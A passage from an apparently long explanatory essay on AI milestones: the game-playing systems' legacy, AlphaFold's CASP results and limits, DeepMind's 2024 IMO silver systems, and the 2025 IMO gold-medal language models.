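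### How the wins fare on the five checks

Nearly all of each system's training prepared it for one game, so there is no unprepared version to compare it with. The best substitute is to look at how the systems performed when conditions changed. OpenAI Five fell short of professional level with a wider choice of heroes, and AlphaStar lost its perfect record against professionals once it had to use the in-game camera. Cicero kept winning when people knew about it, although their suspicion may have made cooperation harder.

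There is some evidence that skills transferred, but only within a game. OpenAI Five had trained with copies of itself as teammates, yet it could play alongside people without further training. This surprised OpenAI, which had assumed cooperation would need separate training. AlphaStar used a separate network for each race, and Cicero's conversation was about Diplomacy.

Most of the computation went into training. The final AlphaStar needed only one high-end consumer graphics card to play. Cicero used more computation during the game because it planned again with each message. As for the number of attempts, DeepMind kept AlphaStar's ten wins secret for over a month and announced them on the day AlphaStar lost a live game. OpenAI has noted that OpenAI Five and AlphaStar both beat good professionals in private before losing to professionals in public. AlphaStar's anonymous games and OpenAI Five's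 four days of public play are therefore better evidence than the private matches.

### What outlasted the games

OpenAI retired OpenAI Five from competition after the match against OG. DeepMind published AlphaStar's online games and an outline of its code. Meta released Cicero's code, which made the later study of its persuasion possible.

These projects were arguably narrow displays, because little of what the systems learned was useful outside their games. OpenAI acknowledges that its method needs an amount of experience that can be impractical to get outside a simulation. AlphaStar needed a large supply of human games, and its designers used their knowledge of StarCraft to decide which features of a strategy to record. Cicero's intents were lists of Diplomacy orders. In January 2019 DeepMind hoped that AlphaStar's techniques would help with weather prediction, climate modelling and language,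 but it based this hope on similarities between the problems and had no results to support it.

The reply is that the projects taught their developers methods and engineering, and the best evidence for this comes from OpenAI. To train OpenAI Five, the company built a system called Rapid, which spread reinforcement learning across thousands of machines. It used Rapid again to train a robotic hand in simulation, and the physical hand could then turn a block to a desired position. The team had also expected Dota 2 to require new kinds of algorithm, but found that it mainly needed to run an existing one, PPO, at a much larger scale. The project showed that PPO kept working at that scale, and OpenAI later used it with people's ratings of answers to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

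Cicero's most likely influence on later systems is its heavy use of test-time compute. Noam Brown, one of its lead researchers, moved to OpenAI in 2023 and worked on o1, a language model that reasons at length before answering. The resemblance is loose, since o1 reasons in text and Cicero's planner calculated probabilities for moves. Alexander Wei, who described how OpenAI reached olympiad gold in 2025, also worked on Cicero.

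Other staff moved on to general-purpose models. Jakub Pachocki, who set the direction of the Dota research with Szymon Sidor, became OpenAI's chief scientist in 2024. Oriol Vinyals, who led AlphaStar with David Silver, became a technical lead of Google's Gemini. Their careers are weaker evidence than the reuse of Rapid, because researchers this capable might well have done the same after working on something else.

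## AlphaFold and the protein-structure contest CASP

DeepMind began working on predicting the shapes of proteins in 2016, the year of AlphaGo's match against Lee. Biologists had wanted a way to do this for half a century. DeepMind entered the field's main contest, CASP, in 2018 and 2020 and came first both times. Its 2020 system, AlphaFold 2, was almost as accurate on thousands of proteins outside the contest, and biologists have since used it widely.

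### The problem and the contest

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, or residues once they are in the chain. There are 20 standard kinds, so a string of letters can describe the sequence of any ordinary protein. Most chains fold into a particular three-dimensional shape, which strongly affects what the protein does. Laboratories can read sequences cheaply, but working out one structure by experiment can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), which introduced AlphaFold 2, put the number of proteins with known structures at around 100,000, compared with billions of known sequences.

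Laboratories deposit the structures they solve in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. A developer could therefore adjust a program until it reproduced these known structures without learning whether it would work on a new protein. John Moult and colleagues founded CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, in 1994 to provide an objective test. Every two years the organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures they have not yet made public. They release the sequences, entrants submit predicted structures, and independent assessors compare these with the experimental results. Assessors may not compete in the parts of the contest they judge (CASP, 2026).

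The best-known score is the global distance test, or GDT. A program lays the predicted chain over the experimental one and finds what percentage of residues lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å) of their true positions. An ångström is a tenth of a nanometre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* gives the formula as the average of the four percentages:

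GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4.

Suppose a prediction for a 100-residue protein places 50 residues within 1 Å of their true positions, 70 within 2 Å, 90 within 4 Å and all 100 within 8 Å. Its GDT is (50 + 70 + 90 + 100) / 4, or 77.5. Now suppose another prediction places 90 residues exactly right, but the other 10, where a drug would bind, are more than 8 Å off. That prediction scores 90, although it would be useless for designing the drug.

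Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who competed in 2018, gives a rough guide to the scale in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (AlQuraishi, 2020). Random predictions score about 20, predictions with the right general shape about 50, and those with an accurate overall shape about 70. A score above 90 requires getting the small details right too. At that level, the differences between the prediction and the experimental structure are about as large as the errors in the experiments, according to a press note reproduced in the International Union of Crystallography's *DeepMind and CASP14*.

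Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition* gives the best median score as 47 in 1994 and about 60 in 2002, after which it stagnated. Progress resumed in the 2010s, when academic groups learned to use evolutionary evidence to predict structure. Related proteins in different species usually fold into similar shapes even though their sequences differ. If two residues touch, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other. Researchers therefore line up the related sequences in a table, called a multiple sequence alignment, and look for columns that change together, since these probably correspond to residues that are close together in space.

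### DeepMind's results in 2018 and 2020

The first AlphaFold, which DeepMind entered at CASP13 in 2018, built on this academic work. A neural network used statistics from the alignment to predict the probabilities of different distances between each pair of residues. DeepMind turned these probabilities into a single function that was lowest for the shapes that fitted them best, then used a standard optimisation method to find a minimum. *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2018) recounts that the team had tried more elaborate ways of folding the chain and switched to this simple one halfway through the contest.

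CASP ranks groups by z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a group's result lies above the average for that target. In free modelling, the category for proteins with no similar known structure, AlphaFold's z-scores totalled 52.8 and the next group's 36.6, according to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*. On a wider set of targets, the totals were 68.3 and 48.2. *A Review of Deep Learning Methods for Antibodies* reports that AlphaFold produced high-accuracy structures for 24 of the 43 free-modelling domains (parts of a protein that fold as units). AlQuraishi judged that the field had made roughly two contests' worth of progress in one, but that the problem remained unsolved.

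For CASP14, in 2020, DeepMind built an entirely different system, AlphaFold 2. In CASP's official ranking, its z-scores over 92 domains added up to 244.0, compared with 90.8 for the next group, led by David Baker at the University of Washington. AlphaFold 2's median GDT was 92.4. Its typical error in placing the chain's backbone was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method.

The organisers found the 2020 targets harder than those of the previous few contests, so an easy set of proteins cannot explain these scores. AlphaFold 2 gave the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets. AlQuraishi found that only five of 93 predictions had a GDT below 70, so the median did not hide many failures. Three of those five proteins were parts of larger complexes that AlphaFold 2 did not model. The other two structures came from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), and proteins studied this way can be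 too floppy to have one well-defined shape. In 2018, AlQuraishi had not expected scores above 90 on most targets until the late 2020s.

CASP's organisers, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), called the results "a solution to the classical protein-folding problem, at least for single proteins" in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*. The word "folding" slightly overstates the result, because AlphaFold 2 predicts only a protein's finished shape. How the chain folds into that shape is a separate problem that remains open.

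### How AlphaFold 2 makes a prediction

**Alignment.** The system first searches large databases for sequences related to the target and lines them up. One database, which DeepMind's team compiled for the purpose, covers 2.2 billion sequences, some of them from organisms in soil and seawater. The system can also use a few known structures of similar proteins, if there are any. The first AlphaFold reduced the alignment to statistics about pairs of residues before passing it to its network, whereas AlphaFold 2's network processes the aligned sequences directly.

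**Paired representations.** The network then keeps two tables of numbers. One represents the alignment, with a row for each related sequence and a column for each residue. The other, the pair representation, has an entry for every pair of residues, which holds what the network has inferred about their relation in space. In each of 48 processing blocks, the network uses patterns in the alignment to update the pair entries, and uses those entries to adjust how much weight it gives different parts of the alignment.

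The network also updates the pair entries in triangles, revising each pair's entry using the entries that link both residues to a third. This discourages sets of predicted distances that no real object could have. For example, if residue A is 5 Å from B, and B is 5 Å from C, then A and C can be at most 10 Å apart, but separate guesses for each pair could easily break this rule.

The next part of the network, the structure module, converts the tables into a shape. It treats each residue as a small rigid piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module moves and rotates them in several rounds. It lets neighbouring residues separate during this process, so it can correct one stretch of the chain without moving the rest. It also predicts the angles of the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone.

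The system refines its result by feeding it back through the whole network, a process called recycling. The version that Jumper and colleagues analysed made four passes. They looked at the intermediate shapes and found that some proteins took their final form within the network's first few blocks. A protein from the virus that causes COVID-19 changed shape several times and needed nearly the full depth of the network.

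Finally, the network predicts how accurate each residue's position is, on a scale of 0 to 100. On 10,795 protein chains newer than its training data, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.76. DeepMind used these estimates to choose among the outputs of five trained versions of the network, and biologists can use them to judge which parts of a prediction to trust.

DeepMind trained the network on structures released by April 2018. It then had a trained version predict the unknown structures of about 350,000 proteins, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new version from scratch on these and the known structures. One training run took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips, or about 1,400 core-days. That is far less than AlphaStar's training took, although the figure excludes the other versions and all the experiments.

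DeepMind used more computation during the contest than it needed to. Hassabis told the CASP14 audience that each protein had taken 5 to 40 GPUs for hours to days, which puzzled AlQuraishi. DeepMind later found that dropping a step that averaged over repeated runs made the system eight times faster with almost no loss of accuracy. The network then took about a minute on one GPU to process a protein of 384 residues, so an ordinary laboratory could get roughly contest-level accuracy at low cost.

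### What the academic groups lacked

AlQuraishi called the 2018 result an indictment of academic science. He estimated that DeepMind's team had about ten people, while perhaps a few hundred academics with decades of experience were working on the problem.

AlQuraishi partly blamed secrecy. Academic groups tended to guard their ideas until each CASP was over, so the field shared what it knew only once every two years, while DeepMind's researchers could share ideas with one another every day. Before CASP13, Jinbo Xu's group had worked out how to predict distances between residues but used a simple method to fold the chain. Yang Zhang's group had sophisticated folding software but gave it cruder information about which residues were in contact. AlQuraishi thinks a combination of the two might have rivalled the first AlphaFold.

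Academic laboratories also had almost no professional software engineers. AlQuraishi guessed that half of DeepMind's gain in 2018 came from a few simple ideas and half from engineering. He thought the team would probably not have found the ideas if it had not been able to test many alternatives quickly.

After CASP14 he put more weight on organisation. DeepMind's researchers were experienced, had few administrative duties and worked towards one shared result, and 18 of them were joint first authors of the CASP14 abstract. Universities have to train students, who then leave, and they reward individual reputations. But he thought the particular people mattered most, and suspected that a different team at DeepMind would have done less well.

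This is the judgement of one well-placed competitor, and nobody has tried giving an academic team the same staff and freedom. DeepMind also started from a great deal of public work. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, stresses that AlphaFold relied on decades of experimental structures and on statistical methods others had developed gradually. Once academics knew that such accuracy was possible, they caught up quickly. On the same day that DeepMind's paper appeared, Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021) published *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, which introduced RoseTTAFold, a system from Baker's laboratory that came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

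AlQuraishi also saw drawbacks in DeepMind's "fast and focused" approach. Several laboratories working over ten years might have published many different ideas, some useful for other problems. Instead the field got one polished solution, and DeepMind said very little at the CASP14 conference about how it worked. He also thought the approach was better suited to answering questions than to finding them, and most of biology has no agreed question with a standard way to score the answers.

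### Why this win carried over

CASP entrants receive a protein's sequence and have to predict its structure, which is also what a biologist with an unsolved protein needs. Work aimed at the contest was therefore also work on the practical problem. Because the test proteins were new, DeepMind could not win by memorising answers. A contest win is much better evidence of broad ability when the contest task is one that people need done.

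Jumper and colleagues tested AlphaFold 2 on structures that laboratories had released after its training data ended. For 3,144 chains with no close match in that data, the median error was 1.46 Å. This is higher than the 0.96 Å at CASP14, but it covers whole chains and so includes errors in how domains are positioned relative to each other, which the contest figure leaves out. Even on these proteins, which nobody had picked for a contest, AlphaFold 2 did far better than its closest rival had done at CASP.

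Experimental structures covered only 17% of the residues in human proteins when Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) applied AlphaFold 2 to nearly all of those proteins in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*. By 2025 the public AlphaFold database held over 214 million predicted structures, according to *A structural and functional bioinformatics study of QTY-designed retinylidene proteins*. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes an even larger open atlas from ESMFold2, a newer system by other developers.

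Particular projects are better evidence of how much predictions help than the number of entries, which mainly shows how easy predictions have become to make. In *Systematic exploration of predicted quaternary structures within pandemic-relevant viral proteomes*, Han, Narain and colleagues ran AlphaFold on the proteins of 2,812 viruses and obtained over 8,000 confident predictions of how two proteins join. They sorted these into 1,598 groups, 471 of which resembled no arrangement found by experiment. These are still only predictions, but virologists can use them to decide what to investigate. At CASP16, in 2024, an assessor also suggested possible improvements to three experimental structures after a comparison with predicted ones.

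In October 2024 Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold work, shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures. Baker received the other half for designing new proteins. The prize reflects what chemists think of the advance, but it does not measure how much faster research has become.

### Where AlphaFold is weak

Some of AlphaFold 2's limits follow from its method, which relies on related sequences. Its accuracy falls substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences. When Jumper and colleagues removed two large sequence databases, the average GDT on the CASP14 proteins fell by 6.1 points, mostly because a few proteins lost 20 points or more. AlQuraishi had thought, from the contest results alone, that accuracy hardly depended on the number of related sequences. The weakness was clear only in the much larger sample outside the contest.

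Mutations are hard for a similar reason. Changing one residue barely alters an alignment of hundreds of sequences, so the system may predict the same shape for a healthy protein and a damaged one. AlQuraishi called this a key test that CASP14 had not settled. At CASP15, in 2022, several groups correctly predicted an unfamiliar rearrangement caused by a single mutation, but that is only one case.

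Many proteins also switch between shapes as they work, but AlphaFold 2 learned to give the shape most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank. CASP16 included ten targets with several distinct shapes. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report that the assessors counted five as partial successes. Entrants predicted a previously unknown shape with high accuracy for only one target, and the Protein Data Bank already held distant relatives of that protein in the same shape.

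### What later contests found

Most successful entrants at CASP16 used some version of AlphaFold. For single proteins the scores had hardly risen since 2022, and the organisers think most predictions already agree with experiment as closely as experimental error allows. Large proteins caused most of the remaining difficulty. Of the 21 targets on which even the best prediction scored below 90, only three had fewer than 500 residues.

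Predictions for complexes of several proteins improved later, with a leap in accuracy at CASP15 after researchers had adapted AlphaFold's approach to them. By CASP16 the best predictions scored about 0.8 out of 1 on average for identifying which residues touch where the proteins meet. Antibodies bound to their targets were much harder to predict, probably because the two proteins have not evolved together, so the alignment holds no clues about where they meet. The most successful group combined AlphaFold with an older physics-based method and still did poorly on three of eight such complexes.

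In May 2024 DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs introduced AlphaFold 3, which also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024, *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*). CASP16 tested it in the new areas:

- **RNA.** There were 42 targets. Almost all predictions were poor unless a related structure was already known, and AlphaFold 3 did worse than the best group, which had added a physics-based method to it. The likeliest reason is a shortage of training data, since the archive gained only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024.
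- **Drug-like molecules bound to proteins.** AlphaFold 3 beat every participating group, with a median error just over 1 Å. About half of its predictions were therefore good enough for a chemist choosing what to make next. But the proteins were mostly familiar drug targets, and the organisers cite a separate study in which accuracy dropped dramatically on unfamiliar combinations.
- **Strength of binding.** Here the entrants largely failed, even after the organisers gave them the correct structures.

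AlphaFold's success depended on an archive that other parts of structural biology do not yet have. A British project, OpenBind, aims to add 500,000 structures of proteins with bound molecules within five years. Its first dataset had 717 (Colbert, 2026, *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*).

The organisers of CASP17 focused on these weak areas, including antibodies, RNA and proteins with several shapes. Moult told STAT in July 2025 that DeepMind, the contest's most famous winner, would make a one-time gift to support CASP for about a year. The results came out in Rome at the end of November 2026. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several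 prediction programs side by side and selects among their structures. The report gives only rankings, so it doesn't show whether the best antibody predictions are now accurate or only better than the others.

General-purpose models are beginning to gain some of the same ability. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well leading coding agents could predict structures within fixed time limits. The agents did reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and structures, and much worse when they could not. Some dependence on databases is normal, since AlphaFold 2 also needs related sequences. A more revealing weakness was that the agents were barely better than chance at choosing among their own attempts. At CASP16, by contrast, AlphaFold 2's confidence scores usually picked out a structure close to the best of about 8,000.

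## The specialised systems that won silver at the 2024 Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2024 two DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Their score would have earned a student a silver medal. Both systems worked in formal languages, and people had to translate the problems for them first.

### How the olympiad became a target

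The IMO dates from 1959. Each country sends up to six secondary-school students. On each of two days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems. The problems come from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and none requires calculus. Students write proofs, and human graders mark each one out of seven, so a perfect score is 42. A correct answer without a proof earns at most one point.

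According to Epoch AI, about 8% of contestants win gold, the next 16% silver and the next 24% bronze. The score needed for gold therefore depends on how well that year's contestants do. Four complete solutions were enough for gold in three of the ten years up to 2024, and the other seven years required five.

The olympiad became a formal goal for AI in September 2019, when *IMO Grand Challenge* (de Moura, 2019) announced a project to build an AI that could win gold. Leonardo de Moura had created Lean, the language for computer-checked proofs, at Microsoft. When someone asked about a reward, he joked that it would be "glory, awards, AI legend status, 7 digit salaries". Under the proposed rules, the AI would receive each problem in Lean and return a proof that Lean could check within ten minutes. The goal was still distant in 2020, when de Moura told Quanta Magazine (*At the Math Olympiad,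 Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold*) that Lean would probably score zero.

Daniel Selsam, another founder, worried about developers tuning their systems to old problems. When Rute (2021), in *The Aim and Timeline IMO Grand Challenge*, asked how the contest would work, Selsam urged researchers not to overstate their results until they had done well on a new IMO.

### Two forecasts

In early 2022 OpenAI published a system that had proved a few olympiad problems in Lean, but acknowledged that it was "still very far from best-student performance". This prompted Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to set out in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* a disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned of the dangers of AI. Christiano put the chance that an AI would win gold at any IMO from 2022 to 2025 at 8%, while Yudkowsky had put it at 16% or more.

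Christiano wrote that a silver would not change his forecasts, but a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. It would also raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt acceleration in AI progress, from 30% to perhaps 50%. He thought a gold would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limited progress more than the steady scaling-up of models did.

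Yudkowsky did not list what he would conclude. Christiano agreed to give Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit if an AI won gold, because Yudkowsky had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had (log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1). If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain only log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit.

Neither forecast properly allowed for how hard developers would try. Christiano came closer, noting that investment in theorem proving had been low, so a win would be weak evidence about fields where many developers already compete. In the comments, he gave a 50% chance of solving one type of hard problem "conditioned on a serious effort", but did not estimate how likely a serious effort was. Yudkowsky's figure was for the capability existing by the end of 2025, however much a company had to spend to create it. A gold could therefore come from faster progress in AI generally or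 from one rich company deciding to pursue it, and these have different implications for 2040. The question resolved in Yudkowsky's favour after the 2025 olympiad.

### AlphaGeometry

Proving a theorem in geometry often means adding something to the diagram. For example, to prove that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C, one can add D, the midpoint of BC, and draw AD. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three matching sides, so their angles match too. Everything after the choice of D is routine, but there are infinitely many points one could add.

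AlphaGeometry, which Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, combines a symbolic engine with a language model. The engine applies fixed rules of geometry and algebra until it can deduce nothing more. If it has not proved the required statement, the language model proposes a new point and the engine tries again.

Very few human proofs exist in a language that such an engine can read, so the team generated its own. It sampled nearly a billion random sets of starting conditions, ran the engine on them, and traced each resulting fact back to the conditions and steps it depended on. This produced over 100 million different theorems, none of which matched a problem in the test. About 9% had proofs that used points not in the theorem itself, and the language model learned from these which points to add.

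The test used 30 IMO problems from 2000 onwards, all expressible in AlphaGeometry's language. The system solved 25, compared with 14 for its engine alone, so the language model seemed to contribute a lot. Later work made that contribution look less special. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) used no language model and instead combined symbolic deduction with Wu's method, a decades-old technique that turns geometry into polynomial equations. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports on adding points at random, and on HAGeo, a system that chooses them by simple rules.

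| Method | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | 14 |
| The same engine with older human-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| Wu's method with symbolic deduction | 21 |
| Points added at random | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Average IMO gold medallist (estimate) | 25.9 |
| HAGeo | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | 30 |

Random points did better than the older human-written rules, so the later study presumably had a stronger engine or made more attempts. Even so, a computer evidently needs much less insight for these problems than a student does. Christiano wrote in 2022 that most IMO geometry was probably solvable "without any kind of AI if you tried hard enough".

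AlphaGeometry could not have attempted the 2024 geometry problem, because the language it used to state problems could not express an equation between sums of angles. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepMind extended that language, raising its coverage of IMO geometry problems since 2000 from 66% to 88%. The team also made the engine over 300 times faster, trained new language models on about 300 million theorems, and ran several searches in parallel that shared the facts they had proved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of 50 problems from 2000 to 2024, slightly above the 40.9 the team estimates for an average gold medallist. Because the team had also used past IMO problems to track its progress, a new problem was a better test.

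### AlphaProof

AlphaProof handles other kinds of mathematics and writes its proofs in Lean. It uses AlphaZero's reinforcement learning method. Each step of a proof is like a move in a game, and the system wins if Lean accepts the finished proof.

A Go program can create its own practice games, but a prover needs problems to work on. DeepMind fine-tuned one of its Gemini models to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the number of resulting formal statements at 80 million. The translations did not have to be accurate because, as *AlphaProof and the IMO* explains, AlphaProof could still practise by trying to prove or disprove a mistranslated problem.

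The language model that suggests proof steps first learned from Lean's main library of mathematics. It then searched for proofs of the translated problems and trained on each proof that Lean accepted, which made it better at finding harder proofs.

Many olympiad problems require an answer, such as the smallest number with some property, as well as a proof. For these, Gemini proposed on the order of a hundred candidate answers for each problem, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one.

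AlphaProof kept training during the contest when it faced a hard problem. It generated variations of the problem, such as versions with an added assumption or a weaker conclusion, and tried to prove them. It learned from its successes until it could prove the original. This specialised the network for a single problem. Thomas Hubert, one of the project's leaders, has suggested that this extra training was crucial.

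DeepMind released only an outline of the system in 2024. The full account, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, by Hubert, Mehta, Sartran and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in November 2025. According to Nature Asia (2025), Hubert and colleagues acknowledge limitations on other kinds of difficult problem, which they leave to future research.

### The 2024 result

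DeepMind's staff translated the six problems by hand. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving the translation. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, taking up to three days. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that all four solutions received full marks, for a total of 28 points. The markers were Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist, and Joseph Myers, chair of the problem selection committee.

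A gold medal required at least 29 points, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. A student who had solved the same four problems would have needed only one point of partial credit on either of the others to win gold.

The published Lean statements include the correct answers, which made some readers suspect that DeepMind had given them to AlphaProof. Lean experts asked about this, and Eric Wieser, who worked on the project, confirmed in *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024) that AlphaProof had received a blank in place of the answer. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, wrote that he would have been "ripping the claim to shreds" if DeepMind had supplied the answers.

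AlphaProof's most impressive success was the sixth problem, which only five students solved. It concerns functions that satisfy at least one of two equations for every pair of inputs. Students were meant to prove general properties of such functions and build on them. AlphaProof instead applied the given condition repeatedly in a long case-by-case analysis, unlike any of the seven solutions in the official guide. Epoch AI thinks this approach won't work for most interesting mathematics. The proof is still correct, though, and the official solutions show what people find natural, which may not be the only useful approach.

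AlphaProof made no progress on the fifth problem, in which a snail has to cross a grid of hidden monsters and the contestant must find the fewest attempts that guarantee success. The problem needs almost no mathematical knowledge, but a "strategy" is awkward to define in Lean, and DeepMind's staff reportedly took over a day to write down the question. People solve such problems by sketching paths and noticing patterns, and neither formal language was suited to that.

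### How much of the silver was preparation

DeepMind prepared specifically for this contest. It trained AlphaProof "for the IMO" on millions of problems over several weeks, and extended AlphaGeometry's language to cover more olympiad questions. DeepMind's acknowledgements list 19 leaders and main contributors for AlphaProof, eight for AlphaGeometry 2, and nine Lean experts. In Wieser's thread, Jason Rute, who works on machine learning for proofs, noted that the main components were standard and concluded that a massive team and massive computing power "can go a long way".

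The contest problems were new, but AlphaProof had practised on a great many similar older ones. Buzzard pointed out that olympiad problems can all be solved with a small, well-defined list of techniques, which makes such practice unusually effective.

The effect of the preparation is easier to see in geometry than elsewhere. AlphaGeometry 2's engine can solve 16 of the 50 past problems by itself, and the complete system solves 42. Nobody tried the 2024 problems on a version of AlphaProof without olympiad-style training, and little of its method would have remained without the translated problems.

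Some evidence suggests skill on geometry problems beyond the IMO. The first AlphaGeometry solved 98.7% of 231 problems from textbooks, regional olympiads and famous theorems. However, these problems were easier, and the engine with human-written rules solved 92.2% of them. There was little such evidence for AlphaProof at first. Epoch AI was surprised that Google had gone a year without showing results from other well-known contests.

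Both systems relied on many attempts. When one of AlphaGeometry 2's language models was limited to its most likely suggestion, it solved 2 of 26 problems that need an added point. With 32 varied suggestions it solved 9, and the full search solved more. This makes the comparison with students less direct, as does the time allowed. Students had nine hours for the whole exam, and Buzzard joked that they would also have solved far more with three days per problem. Epoch AI considers the extra time unimportant because engineers can usually make a working system faster. That is reasonable when judging what computers can do at all, but the silver medal was based on a comparison with people who had a time limit.

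The systems could do very little outside their own formal languages. AlphaGeometry 2 could not express problems with inequalities, solid figures or a variable number of points. AlphaProof could write only Lean, so Lean experts had to add comments to make its proofs easier to follow. AlphaProof also depended on Lean's library, and Buzzard said that in his own field even the statements of interesting conjectures were well beyond what Lean could then express. Kim Morrison, another Lean expert in the thread, was more hopeful, arguing that researchers often need to know whether some minor statement is true, and that a system that sometimes proved one would help them even if nobody could read the proof.

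Formal provers have since become much stronger. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two of them, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a leading contest for undergraduates. It also reports that AxiomProver and Harmonic's Aristotle have formalised solutions to open research problems. DeepMind instead reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad with a general-purpose model that wrote its proofs in English, as Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.

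## The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad gold medals

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that one of its language models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in Australia. Both models earned 35 of the 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal. Unlike DeepMind's silver-medal systems of 2024, the new models read the official problems and wrote their proofs in English, and worked within the students' time limit. Neither used the internet or any mathematical software.

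Both systems were versions of general-purpose models, so their medals look like better evidence of broad ability than a win by a Go program. How much better depends on how much of the score came from preparing for this contest and on how hard the five problems they solved were.

### The scores and the marking

*DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (Davis and Marcus, 2025) reports that 72 of the 630 contestants won gold and 26 scored higher than the DeepMind and OpenAI models. Both models solved problems 1 to 5 and scored zero on problem 6, which only six contestants solved completely. OpenAI's model used a lot of computation on problem 6 and then returned "no answer". This pleased the OpenAI team, because language models often produce a convincing but false proof when they can't solve a problem.

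Google's answers went to the olympiad's coordinators, who also mark the students' scripts. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed the 35 points and said the graders had found the solutions clear and precise. But Luong and Lockhart note that the coordinators checked only the answers, not the system or process behind them. OpenAI organised its own marking, in which three former medallists read each proof and had to agree on the score.

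The official marking may have been less thorough than it sounds. In *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, one of the markers recalls company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to assess scripts on the spot. When marking students' scripts, coordinators follow a confidential marking scheme, hear from the team leaders and discuss hard cases with one another. A stricter reading could have mattered, because losing one point would have turned either gold into a silver. According to *Gemini Deep Think learns math, wins gold medal at International Math Olympiad*, Thang Luong, who led Google's effort, made the same point about developers who had skipped the official process.

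However, both companies published their proofs, and the scores have held up. Davis, who once placed sixth in the US olympiad, and Marcus accept all ten proofs as correct, though they found Google's better written. On problem 2, a geometry question, Google's model gave a classical argument of the kind a student would write. OpenAI's model turned the diagram into equations and worked through more than 300 lines of algebra.

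### How each developer prepared

OpenAI's core team was Alexander Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown. In Sequoia Capital's interview with them, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei says the ideas had started coming together about six months earlier and the final push for the olympiad took only a couple of months. Brown credits Wei with most of the work. About two months before the contest, another OpenAI researcher told Brown he was willing to bet against a gold at two-to-one odds, which implies he gave it less than a one-in-three chance.

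The team was working on tasks that are hard to verify. Reinforcement learning in mathematics had mostly relied on problems with a single final answer. A proof can run to several pages and take an expert hours to mark, so deciding which attempts to reward is much harder. Wei says the first encouraging sign was progress on such tasks. The team has not explained how it produced the rewards.

OpenAI also gave the model far more test-time compute, letting it work for hours and pursue many lines of work in parallel. Hsu told Scientific American, in *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, that the extra time brought surprising gains on an internal test set. Hsu began to think gold might be within reach after Wei graded those results.

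Brown told Sequoia Capital that projects such as Cicero, which he and Wei had worked on, took years. With AI advancing so quickly, he said, building another system for a single task did not seem the best use of time. The team avoided Lean for the same reason. In the announcement that Willison reproduces, Brown wrote that the team's system "isn't an IMO-specific model".

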